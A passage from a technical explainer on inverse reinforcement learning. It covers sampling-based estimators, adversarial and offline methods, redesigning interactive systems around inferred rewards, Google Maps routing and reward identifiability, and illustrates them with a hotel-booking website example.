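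Sampling doesn't fix the path formula's error with gambles. When all trajectories have the same length and each state offers the same number of actions, a baseline that chooses actions with equal probability makes U(τ) constant. P then becomes the approximate formula that Ziebart and colleagues used in 2008, which still predicts that 94 per cent of visitors will press the mystery-deal button.

### When the weights become unreliable

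The mystery-deal button also shows how a few samples can decide the result. A session with a win, worth 5 units, has a weight of e^5, or 148. A session with a loss has a weight of 0.007, and one without a press has a weight of 1. Suppose the script presses the button in ten of twenty sessions. If exactly one press wins, the estimated share of visitors who press is 94 per cent. If none wins, which happens 35 per cent of the time, the estimate is 0.7 per cent.

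A common check is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the sample with one win it is 1.1, so the 20 sessions are equivalent to little more than one. The check would miss the problem in the sample with no wins, where the weights look well behaved because the important trajectory is absent.

Shkurti's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, list dominant weights as one of three hazards, along with high variance and trajectories that the sampler can never produce. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that the estimate of Z is unbiased as long as the sampler gives every trajectory a positive probability. If the script never opens the map view, reweighting cannot supply the missing sessions.

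The problem is worse in long sessions because the per-step probability ratios multiply together. If the baseline makes each action twice as likely as the sampler does, the ratio after 20 steps exceeds one million. Kang notes that the variance of this kind of estimate can grow exponentially with session length.

### Racetrack, grid and ball-in-a-cup

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was a simulated racetrack with 5,100 combinations of position and velocity. Acceleration and braking worked 90 per cent of the time at low speed and 20 per cent at high speed. The methods received ten expert demonstrations plus sampled trajectories. Relative-entropy IRL used those samples for its gradient, while maximum-entropy IRL used them to estimate the transition function.

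Both methods recovered rewards close to the true one and led to nearly optimal driving. The researchers made the task considerably easier for maximum entropy by supplying the list of possible next states, which left only the success probabilities to estimate. Every race also began on the same line, so a few samples covered the relevant states.

The second task was a 50-by-50 grid. Moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the goal gave a reward of 1, and about a third of the other cells gave −1. Each trajectory started in a random cell, which spread the samples thinly over the grid. There were again ten demonstrations. Maximum entropy with a learned transition model missed the high reward at the goal, and its policy earned about zero per step. Relative entropy recovered a reward similar to the expert's with only ten randomly sampled trajectories.

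The researchers attribute the failure to the inaccurate transition model. The result is therefore evidence that sampling works better than relying on a badly estimated model. It does not show that relative-entropy IRL would beat maximum-entropy IRL on a site whose transitions the designer knows well.

The third task was ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string into a small cup. The researchers recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed, and used them as starting points when searching for a policy under the inferred reward. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, the resulting policy caught the ball every time. A version of maximum-margin planning that also worked without a transition model needed more samples.

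The true reward was unknown, so the researchers measured success by whether the ball landed in the cup. The inferred reward used 29 features, with a separate weight for each at ten stages of the movement. One feature recorded whether the ball was in the cup. The search began near human movements. The experiment shows that the inferred reward was good enough to complete the task, given a feature that described success. Website logs rarely contain such a feature, because a visitor's satisfaction with a booking is harder to record than the booking itself.

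### Guided cost learning: moving the sampler

A fixed sampler may rarely produce the trajectories that matter. The ideal one would produce trajectories in proportion to the exponential of their reward, but the reward is what the analyst is trying to find. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improve the sampler and the reward together. They fit a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, in a repeated cycle:

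1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to a pool.
2. Adjust the reward to make the demonstrations more probable, using the weighted pool to estimate Z.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new reward, with a limit on how far it can move in one step.

Gleave and Toyer point out that the policy need not be optimal for the current reward, because the importance weights correct for the difference. This avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem each time the reward changes.

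Finn and colleagues represented the reward with a neural network, so nobody had to choose features such as clicks or pounds by hand. With small batches, this flexibility let the network keep raising the reward of the demonstrations without a matching rise in the estimate of Z. Adding demonstrations to the pool prevented this. The researchers also penalised abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory and, for tasks with a clear end point, costs that did not fall steadily towards the goal. The second penalty suits a robot reaching for a dish rack better than a visitor who browses, backtracks and compares.

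"Guided Cost Learning" compared its method with relative-entropy IRL on a real two-armed robot. Both methods used neural-network cost functions and began with a controller fitted to human demonstrations. One task was to place a plate gently in a rack, and the other was to pour 15 almonds into a cup.

| Method | Plates placed successfully | Almonds in the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy IRL | 0% | 10% |
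| Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, finished cost reused for new positions | 100% | 34% |

The last row matters most for inferring a goal. When the researchers optimised a new policy using the final cost function learned for pouring, performance fell to 34 per cent. They describe the learned cost functions as local, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function for hard tasks. That may be enough for a robot builder, but a designer who wants to serve a visitor's goal on a different site needs the cost function itself.

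In a separate simulation with known behaviour, they left out the importance weights, as some earlier work had suggested, and the learned behaviour had roughly the right average but too much spread. On the booking site, the spread of choices is the evidence for how strongly visitors prefer one option, so this error would distort the strength of the inferred preference.

### Adversarial IRL: telling visitors from a policy

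A generative adversarial network consists of two models trained against each other. A generator produces imitations, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. When this setup is used for IRL, the generator is a policy and the real data are the recorded demonstrations.

An earlier proposal applied the discriminator to whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this version learned poorly because its estimates varied too much. On a simulated four-legged robot it scored 461, against 1,538 for the demonstrator. Their own method, which judges one step at a time, scored 1,239. In its simplest form, the discriminator is

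D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where D is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrations, π is the current policy, and f is the function to be learned.

Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm first holds the policy fixed and adjusts f to distinguish demonstrated steps from generated ones. It then improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. Substituting the formula for D reduces this reward to f(s,a) − log π(a|s), which is the learned reward plus the entropy bonus from maximum-causal-entropy IRL.

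Under ideal training, the policy ends up behaving exactly like the demonstrators. Demonstrated and generated steps are then equally common everywhere, so the best possible discriminator assigns a probability of one-half to each. D equals one-half only when exp f(s,a) = π(a|s), which gives

f(s,a) = log π(a|s).

On the booking site, f is log 0.73, or −0.31, for sorting and log 0.27, or −1.31, for taking the first offer. The difference is again 0.99. Kang stresses that f contains no more information than the demonstrators' choice probabilities, which, on a small site, an analyst could estimate directly by counting choices.

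In the soft-optimal model, log π(a|s) equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is compared with the value of being in that state. The advantage combines the immediate reward with everything that follows, so a high advantage for opening a hotel's page could mean that visitors enjoy the page or that it leads to a good booking. Fu and colleagues add a term to separate the two, but it works only under restrictive conditions.

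Their experiments also included generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses an unrestricted discriminator and aims only to copy behaviour. The two methods imitated about equally well, but at the optimum of training the unrestricted discriminator outputs one-half everywhere, so it contains no reward.

Adversarial IRL needs new trajectories each time the policy changes, so it cannot work from a fixed log alone. A website owner could generate these by running simulated visitors on a test copy of the site, far more cheaply than a laboratory can run a robot. But the copy would not reproduce what visitors do elsewhere, such as checking a competitor's price before coming back. Kang adds that the alternating updates can fail to converge or can settle at a poor solution.

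### IQ-Learn: one function for policy and reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest between two models by learning only the action value Q(s,a). The soft-optimal policy follows from Q directly, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

Training maximises the average of this reward over the demonstrated steps, minus the value of the starting states and a penalty on large rewards. This objective is concave in Q, so it has a single peak, but the search can still fail to find it when a neural network represents Q. IQ-Learn can train on a fixed log alone or also use new trajectories. On Atari games it outperformed earlier methods by a factor of three to seven with a third of the environment steps. In benchmark tests, its rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

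A high correlation doesn't establish which reward a particular user has. Kang shows that, apart from the penalty, the objective is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the demonstrated actions. Adding 10 to the value of both actions on the list page leaves the policy unchanged, so the data can't distinguish the two sets of values. The penalty determines which set is selected, so the inferred rewards depend partly on the designer's settings, as they did with λ and Rmax in Ng and Russell's method.

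### Working from a fixed log

Some recent guarantees assume more than a log of past visits, which is what most websites start with. In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) prove that their algorithm finds a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal, using a number of samples that grows as 1/ε². The number needed to bring the resulting policy within ε of the expert's grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error requires 16 times as many samples. Their proof assumes a generative model, a simulator that the algorithm can query for next states.

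Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only a log. It estimates the transition function from the log, then alternates between computing a policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward to fit the recorded actions. A penalty discourages the policy from relying on states that the log barely covers. But the data needed to estimate the transitions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

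*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025; revised June 2026) presents a method that avoids estimating the transitions. Like IQ-Learn, it learns Q directly, but it replaces the preference for small rewards with an explicit assumption that the analyst knows the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. On the booking site, the analyst might set the reward for taking the first offer to zero.

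The method minimises the sum of two losses. One is the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, which determines the differences between action values within each state. The other is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action, which fixes the overall level of the values. The reward for every other action then follows from the Bellman equation.

The second loss contains an average over next states, but the log normally shows only one next state for each recorded step. Using that one state in place of the average creates a bias. Suppose the mystery-deal button is the anchor, with no immediate reward, and leads to a state worth 5 one time in ten and a state worth −5 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the correct action value is −4. Even at this value, the squared error against the individual outcomes averages 9, however much data the analyst collects. A wrong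 model could reduce this error to zero by giving both states the same value. Kang and colleagues correct the bias with a second function that learns the average next-state value, and they train the two functions alternately.

They prove that, under their assumptions, the procedure converges to the true action values, with a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√N for N recorded steps. They assume, among other things, that people follow the soft-optimal policy and that the analyst knows the anchor rewards. In simulations based on Rust's problem of when to replace a bus engine, including versions with very large state spaces, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives. The simulated decision-makers followed the assumed model, so these tests measure how well the estimator works when that model is true, not whether website visitors follow it. The method also recovers rewards only for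 states that appear in the data.

A designer may also need the transition function later, even if the method estimated the reward without it. If the booking site offers a £5 coupon for sorting, the analyst can add the coupon's value to the inferred reward and compute a new policy from the same log. But if the site changes which page a button opens, the old log no longer shows what happens after a user clicks it. Kang and colleagues state that the analyst must then estimate the transition function, model the change to it, and plan with the result.

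## Redesigning a system around the inferred reward

A designer who knows what visitors want can change the site so that they get more of it. In MDP terms, the designer controls the transition function T and can look for one that lets users collect more reward. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a procedure called the Interactive System Optimizer (ISO). It infers a reward function from logs, computes a new T for that reward, releases the changed system and repeats with new logs. They propose it as a replacement for hand-made targets such as clicks or relevance scores, which are expensive to maintain and rarely match what users experience.

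### Seven assumptions

Li and colleagues state three assumptions about the system and four about its users:

1. The system's goal is to improve users' experience, by giving them more value for less effort.
2. The system already has some value for users, and the designer can improve it gradually, in repeated rounds.
3. The designer can change the system, but some steps remain compulsory. Nobody can book a hotel without giving payment details, for example.
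4. Users have a reason to keep using a system if they get some value from it.
5. Users behave in roughly the same way, so one reward function can represent all of them.
6. Users try to maximise the value they get.
7. Users need not give feedback, but their actions are implicit signs of satisfaction or frustration.

Some of these can easily fail on a commercial site. A booking site's owner may earn more from an expensive room than from a cheap one, in which case the owner's goal differs from the visitor's. People may also keep clicking because they can't find the cancel button, and a designer who takes continued use as a sign of value would count those clicks in the site's favour.

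### Swapping the roles of user and system

ISO measures the quality of a system by the value that a user would get from it by behaving optimally. Write V_*(T) for the highest value that any user policy can reach under T. The designer then looks for

T* = argmax V_*(T),

choosing among the transition functions that the system's constraints allow. Without constraints the answer would be trivial, because the best system would send every user to the highest-reward page after one click.

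The best site depends on how people behave, and people behave differently on a different site. ISO deals with this by changing one at a time:

1. Infer the reward function r from the current logs.
2. Solve the MDP with that reward to find the user's policy, π, under the current T.
3. Hold π fixed and swap the roles, so that the system becomes the agent and the user becomes its environment.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the system's best policy. This policy is the new T.
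5. Release the new system, let users adapt, collect new logs and repeat until neither the system nor the users' behaviour changes.

The swap is possible because T already has the form of a policy. It gives the probability of each next page, given the current page and the user's click. In the swapped problem, a state is a page together with a click, and an action is the next page the system shows. The user's policy π supplies the transition probabilities, since it determines what the user will click on the new page. The user's reward for each page and the discount factor stay the same.

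The designer of the booking site has to keep the list page but can reorder it to put the cheapest room at the top. If visitors behave as before, the 27 in 100 who take the top offer now get the cheapest room too, and the average inferred reward rises by about 0.3, as it did with forced sorting. Visitors then adapt and stop sorting.

The real gain could be larger, because the inferred value of sorting is reduced by the effort of two extra clicks, which the redesign removes. It could also be smaller if some of the 27 had private reasons for choosing the first hotel, which is now harder to find.

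If r is the true reward and users always respond optimally, neither step of the cycle can make them worse off. The redesign step finds the best T for their present behaviour, and they then find the best behaviour for the new T. The cycle may still stop short of the best possible design, because it never changes T and behaviour together. When r is only an estimate, the redesign step raises the estimated value, but the true value can fall.

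### A simulation with 64 states

Li and colleagues tested ISO only on simulated users. Their first simulated system had 64 states with four actions in each. A random quarter of the states gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave nothing. A fixed map determined which states could follow each action, and ISO could change only the probabilities of reaching them. They tried maps with 2, 8 and 32 possible next states per action. They ran about 100 rounds on each of 40 random systems, with 15,000 trajectories of 30 to 40 steps in each dataset.

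Maximum-entropy IRL inferred the reward from the trajectories alone. A comparison method also received an exact score for every trajectory, so it could recover the true reward by regression. Its results show how much a redesign could achieve if the designer knew what users wanted.

The researchers also made the users less reliable in two ways. In the "contrary" datasets, some sessions came from users who always took the action an optimal user would be least likely to take. In the "noisy" datasets, every user had some chance at each step of not taking the best action. The table shows each system's value to a user who behaves optimally under the true reward.

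| Possible next states | Initial system | Redesign with true reward | Redesign with inferred reward | 20% contrary | 60% contrary | 20% noisy | 60% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.21 | 2.45 | 2.52 | 1.92 | 2.40 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.21 | 4.04 | 3.94 | 3.41 | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.71 | 3.90 | 3.72 |

The inferred reward achieved about 81 per cent of the gain available with the true reward when there were 2 possible next states, and about 92 per cent when there were 8. With 32, it achieved about 35 per cent, raising value from 1.50 to 2.45 when the true reward could have raised it to 4.21.

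The paper gives the improvement from 1.50 to 4.21 as "281%", which is easy to misread because it is the final value as a share of the initial value. The increase is 181 per cent. *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Grotov and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports that ISO increases value by at least 127 per cent. In the 2020 results, the smallest improvement is from 2.92 to 3.71. The final value is again 127 per cent as a share of the initial value, so the increase is 27 per cent.

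Unreliable users did less damage than one might expect. When 20 per cent of sessions were contrary, every result stayed within about 0.1 of the result for reliable users. Even at 60 per cent, the redesign with 8 possible next states achieved 64 per cent of the available gain. The layout of the simulation may explain this. Only 16 of the 64 states carried a reward, so if the reliable 40 per cent of sessions stayed in those 16 and the contrary 60 per cent wandered over the other 48, each rewarded state would still get twice as many visits as each unrewarded one. But people who struggle with a real site may well all make the same mistake, and their visits would then concentrate on the wrong page.

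The test was also favourable to IRL because the reliable users followed a soft-optimal policy, as maximum-entropy IRL assumes.

### Why the estimates got worse

Redesigning the system made the reward harder to infer. In each round, ISO steers users towards states with high estimated reward, and with 32 possible next states it has a lot of freedom to do so. Li and colleagues found that this made sessions more alike, with most passing through the same states. The next log then contained less evidence about the other states, and the quality of the inferred reward fell from round to round.

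The same would happen on the booking site. Once the cheapest room is at the top, nearly everyone may take it without looking further. The new log would contain almost no cases of visitors weighing price against anything else, so the designer could not learn from it whether they would pay £20 more for a hotel near the station.

ISO draws a new dataset in every round. But if users' rewards stay fixed, as the method assumes, the old logs are still good evidence about those rewards. A designer could fit one reward function to all the logs, pairing each log with the transition function in use when it was recorded. Showing a few visitors a less optimised version of the site would also keep some variety in the data.

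The choice of estimator may also have contributed to the poor result. Li and colleagues give the version of the 2008 path formula for actions with only one possible result, but here an action has 32.

### A penalty on large changes

The second simulation was closer to a modern system. Fifty numbers described each state, users had ten actions, and neural networks represented the reward, the user's policy and the system's policy. The researchers used adversarial IRL to infer the reward from 20,000 trajectories. They ran three rounds on each of five randomly initialised systems.

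People struggle with abrupt changes to a familiar system, so the redesign step included a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new T and the old one. Suppose a button opens page A nine times in ten and page B otherwise. A redesign that always opens A has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or 0.11, while one that always opens B has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.3. If the new system opens a page that the old one never did, the divergence is infinite. This did not matter in the simulation, where any state could follow any other with some small probability. On most websites a button opens exactly one page, so a designer would need a different penalty to allow any new links.

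When Li and colleagues supplied the true reward, a weaker penalty improved the system more. The inferred reward also improved the system, but by less, except under the strongest penalty. The researchers suspect that this penalty disturbed the training. ISO still worked when they replaced the users' true policy with an inferred one, so a designer could run the whole redesign offline and involve real users only to collect the logs.

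The researchers got those results with a simple reward function they had written by hand. When they used a randomly initialised network as the users' true reward, the gains shrank, and in some settings the average return fell after the first round. They point out that real preferences are unlikely to be random and that companies test real systems before launch. Still, the drop shows that a redesign based on a poor estimate can leave users worse off than no redesign.

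Li and colleagues list several other limitations. ISO needs many high-quality sessions, which are expensive to collect, and a real system's users may not share a reward function. Adversarial training is difficult when behaviour is complex. The swapped problem can also become enormous, because the system's actions are all the pages it could show. For example, 20 hotels on a page can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways.

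Some of the same researchers had already worked with real logs. In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2017) applied maximum-entropy IRL to 4,694 sessions at the displays of an archaeological museum. They fitted separate reward functions for adults and children. The weight on architecture, for example, was −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children. They did not change the displays or check the weights against visitors' own accounts.

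### What Google Maps measured

Google Maps has used IRL with real people on a far larger scale. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips, using a road network with about 200 million states. Google Maps cannot change the roads, so it uses the inferred reward to recommend routes.

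Maximum-entropy IRL was too slow at this scale because its backward pass accounts for every possible route to the destination. The researchers' method accounts for all routes only over the next H decisions, then assumes that the traveller takes the single best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. With H = 10, training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum-entropy IRL and the predictions were slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, working out the next stretch carefully and the rest roughly.

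Learning a reward function also let the system run with little computation. Google can compute the reward of every road segment once, store the results and use an ordinary route-finder for any start and destination. With a learned policy, it would have to run the policy again at every step of each requested route.

The 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality" is a relative gain in what Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, calls the route match rate, which is how often the model's best route exactly matched the traveller's. For driving worldwide, the rate rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent over a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties. The average overlap between the predicted and actual routes rose less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the match rate rose from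 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a relative gain of 24 per cent. The two-wheeler figure comes from nine test cities because worldwide data were not available, although Barnes describes both gains as global.

A higher match rate means that the model predicts people's routes better, but it doesn't establish that they had better journeys. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of them probably took a road because they were following the app's directions, and a model that matches those trips partly reproduces the app's earlier advice. Barnes also mentions "intuitive wins" in live A/B experiments, which give some users the new version and others the old one, but reports no figures for travel time or satisfaction.

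An example from Nottingham makes it plausible that routing with the inferred reward helps drivers. Google's data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers used the road anyway. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which removed the detour. But that reward corrects an error in the map and has little to do with how much drivers like the road. Barnes and colleagues accept that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's true preferences.

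Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are adjustments for individual road segments, and these produce the largest gain in accuracy. In the nine test cities, the baseline matched 42.7 per cent of drives. A reward based on general features such as distance and road type matched 45.5 per cent, while one with an adjustment for every segment matched 49.3 per cent. Adding a neural network raised this to 50.3 per cent. An adjustment for one segment contains no information about a road that hasn't been built. A website designer who fitted a separate reward to every existing page would have the same difficulty predicting whether visitors would like a new one.

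### Recent studies of user logs

*MTRec* (2025) tested an inferred reward on people using a live service. In its opening example, a reader clicks on an attractive headline and feels uncomfortable after reading the article. The click looks like approval, but the reader may avoid similar stories afterwards, which is evidence about the reader's "mental reward". The method treats the user as the agent, with clicking and skipping as the actions, and uses a version of IQ-Learn to estimate a range of possible rewards for each action. The recommender then trains on these rewards as well as on clicks.

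In a seven-day A/B test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, average viewing time rose by about 7 per cent. *MTRec* presents this as evidence of better recommendations, but viewing time cannot show whether people watched more because they were more satisfied or because they found the videos harder to stop watching.

The paper acknowledges that the mental rewards are almost impossible to check directly, because nobody has recorded the true ones. Part of its indirect evidence is that users took many actions with low inferred rewards, which it interprets as a mismatch between actions and preferences. But the soft-optimal model would produce low-reward actions even if nobody regretted anything, because users in that model sometimes pick worse options and can accept a low reward now for a higher one later.

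*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records from 46 Amazon shoppers who had also completed personality and shopping surveys, which gave the researchers a better way to check their inferences. Their method produces a description in words instead of a numerical reward. A language model reconstructs the options on each page, proposes beliefs that would explain the shopper's choice, and combines them into a profile.

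The inferred profiles helped predict behaviour. In a test on 15 of the shoppers, a language model predicted the exact next action 25.7 per cent of the time with the inferred profile, 19.1 per cent without a profile, and 17.1 per cent with a profile based on interviews and surveys. The inferred profiles were much less informative about personality. Their personality scores had an average correlation of 0.10 with the shoppers' own answers (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26), and their estimates of shopping attitudes were off by an average of 0.94 points on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues warn that the inferred profiles may have predicted actions better partly because of their format, and that the result does not mean they capture the user better than an interview does.

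Users of AI assistants seldom say what they think of an answer. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on real conversations from the WildChat collection. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82 per cent of users' next messages contained no explicit feedback and 17 per cent contained negative feedback. Most of the messages without feedback were unrelated new requests, which made up about 70 per cent of the whole sample. A new request could mean that the answer was good enough or that the user had given up on it. Some of the explicit feedback was misleading, such as complaints after an assistant had correctly refused a request.

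Other recent work has aims that require less of the inferred reward. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) learns a reward from recommendation histories and uses it to rank the next item a user responded to positively against randomly chosen alternatives. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network to describe the behaviour of real Reddit users. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is a theoretical study of cases where users are still finding out what they like, as they might be with a film recommender. Such cases conflict with ISO's assumption that users already behave almost optimally.

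None of these studies infers a reward from real users' behaviour, changes the system and infers the reward again. In *SimGym*, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) at the e-commerce company Shopify study interface changes with simulated buyers instead. They extract buyers' profiles and intentions from shops' logs and have language-model agents with those profiles use the old and new versions of a shop. They compare the agents' behaviour with what real buyers did when the shop made the same change. A designer could similarly check an inferred reward by using it to predict how visitors will respond to a redesign and comparing the prediction with the new log.

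## Which rewards the same behaviour cannot tell apart, and when that matters

Many reward functions produce the same behaviour, so even unlimited sessions from the booking site wouldn't settle what visitors want. They would show only how often visitors take each action on each page. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited behavioural data would determine it, up to harmless differences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make "harmless" depend on how the reward will be used. Differences are harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. An inferred reward can therefore be good enough for predicting clicks on the present site but useless for choosing a new design.

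### Potential shaping

In the soft-optimal model, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Putting the two together gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The log gives the policy π and the transition probabilities T, but no information about the value function V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any function of the state chosen as V, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy.

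Now suppose that two reward functions, r1 and r2, produce the same policy and have soft values V1 and V2. Subtracting one formula from the other removes log π and leaves

r1(s,a) − r2(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ = V1 − V2.

Adding a term of this form to a reward is called potential shaping. Conversely, potential shaping never changes the soft-optimal policy. Q(s,a) + Φ(s) solves the new soft Bellman equation, because the subtracted γE[Φ(s′)] cancels the increase in the value of the next state. Every action in a state gains the same Φ(s), so the action probabilities stay the same. Two rewards therefore give the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Some papers give Φ the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the result.

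Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the log supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one value of Φ for each state.

Some of the rewards that fit are odd. If V is zero everywhere, the formula gives a reward of log 0.73, or −0.31, for sorting, −1.31 for taking the first offer, and zero for the room. A visitor with this reward prefers sorting to taking the first offer and is indifferent to which room they get. They would behave the same way as a visitor who wants the cheaper room, so we can't tell the two apart from the log. We can't infer the discount factor γ from the log either, because the formula works for any γ.

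### A false 5

To see what shaping can do to a redesign, we can treat the sorted list as a separate page and ignore discounting. Suppose visitors' true reward is 0.99 for having booked the cheaper room and zero for everything else. If Φ is −5 on the sorted page and zero elsewhere, the shaped reward adds 5 for pressing "sort" and subtracts 5 for any action on the sorted page. Sorting is still worth 0.99 in total, and 73 per cent of visitors still sort.

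This does no harm while T is fixed. Each step adds Φ for the current state and subtracts the discounted average Φ for the next one, so the terms cancel in pairs along a session. If Φ is zero where sessions end, only Φ at the start remains. The value of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the same policy is best under both the false reward and the true one.

Suppose the designer changes the sort button so that it books the cheaper room directly, which removes the sorted page and the −5 with it. Sorting is still worth 0.99 to the visitor, but under the false reward it is worth 5.99, so the analyst predicts that more than 99 per cent of visitors will sort. If the new button also added a fee of 3 units, the true total would be −2.01, worse than the first offer, but the total under the false reward would be 2.99. A designer who relied on the false reward would build a site that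 made visitors worse off. With Φ set to +5 instead, the designer would reject good redesigns.

The size of the error follows from the shaping term, which uses the old transitions. Under the new ones, the inferred reward equals the true reward, plus a shaping term that is harmless on the new site, plus

γ(E_new[Φ(s′)] − E_old[Φ(s′)]).

This leftover is zero for any action that still leads where it did before. For the new sort button, it is 0 − (−5), the false 5. A procedure such as ISO, which searches for the T with the highest estimated reward, tends to find changes with a large positive leftover.

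The leftover error is small if the change is small. If the sort button skipped the sorted page only 2 per cent of the time, the error would be 0.1. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned in one environment transfers to slightly different ones. But a website redesign is usually a larger change, because it alters where a button leads for everyone who presses it.

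### Whole sessions and single steps

The false reward leaves the total for each complete session unchanged. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this for soft-optimal users who start in the same state and whose actions have deterministic outcomes. Under these conditions, unlimited data determine the total reward of every possible session, up to a constant. They call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability would also determine how the total divides among the steps. That division matters for a redesign, which combines pieces of old sessions into new ones.

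People's choices contain information only about things those choices can affect, so when outcomes are random, even the totals can be impossible to recover. Kim and colleagues imagine an environment in which every action is equally likely to lead to any state, and one state is worth 10 more than the others. A soft-optimal person acts completely at random there, and would do the same if all states were worth the same.

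### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Economists call a prediction about a changed environment a counterfactual. Some counterfactuals have the same answer under every reward that fits the observed behaviour, and the theorem gives several examples.

If the designer leaves T unchanged and adds a known amount to the reward for one action, every reward function that fitted the old log changes by that amount. The functions therefore still differ only by shaping, and all predict the same new policy. They also give the same figure for how much better off each visitor is, because shaping shifts the value of state s by the same Φ(s) before and after the change. The same holds if the designer removes a button, provided that the remaining buttons lead where they did before.

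Behaviour is harder to predict when T changes. Kim and colleagues mention a bank that wants to predict how its customers would behave in a different economic climate. If the new climate only added a known cost to each loan, the old log could be enough. But a recession also changes what is likely to happen after someone borrows, and rewards that fit the old log can then lead to different predictions.

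A £5 coupon for sorting is one of the easy cases only if the analyst knows its value in units of reward. That requires knowing what a pound is worth to visitors, which the booking log doesn't show.

### Clicks and pounds that always come together

An analyst can rule out the false 5 by insisting that the reward depend only on clicks and money. Let m be the value of a pound and c the cost of a click. Everyone who sorted made two extra clicks and saved £20, so, rounding 0.99 to 1, the log establishes only that

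20m − 2c = 1.

One solution is m = 0.05 and c = 0, which means visitors don't mind clicking. Another is m = 0.1 and c = 0.5, which means a click is as bad as losing £5. Both predict that 73 per cent of visitors will sort.

Suppose the designer is considering a deal-finder that takes 8 extra clicks and saves £30. Under the first solution, it is worth +1.5 and 82 per cent of visitors would choose it over the first offer. Under the second, it is worth −1 and 27 per cent would choose it. The coupon for sorting would raise the share who sort to 78 per cent under one solution and 82 per cent under the other.

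The two solutions give the same prediction for any option that saves £10 for each extra click. A single click that saves £10 is worth 0.5 in both cases, and 62 per cent would choose it. So an analyst can safely predict choices without knowing m or c, as long as the new option has the same ratio of savings to clicks as the options already observed.

This ambiguity is separate from potential shaping, but more data of the same kind would remove neither. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes both in terms of curvature, which measures how much the user's best policy responds when the reward changes in a given direction. When curvature is high, a few sessions are enough to estimate the reward in that direction. On the booking site, raising m by 0.01 and c by 0.1 together doesn't change what visitors do, so the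 curvature in that direction is zero and no number of sessions would be enough.

### Scale, unseen pages and perfect choices

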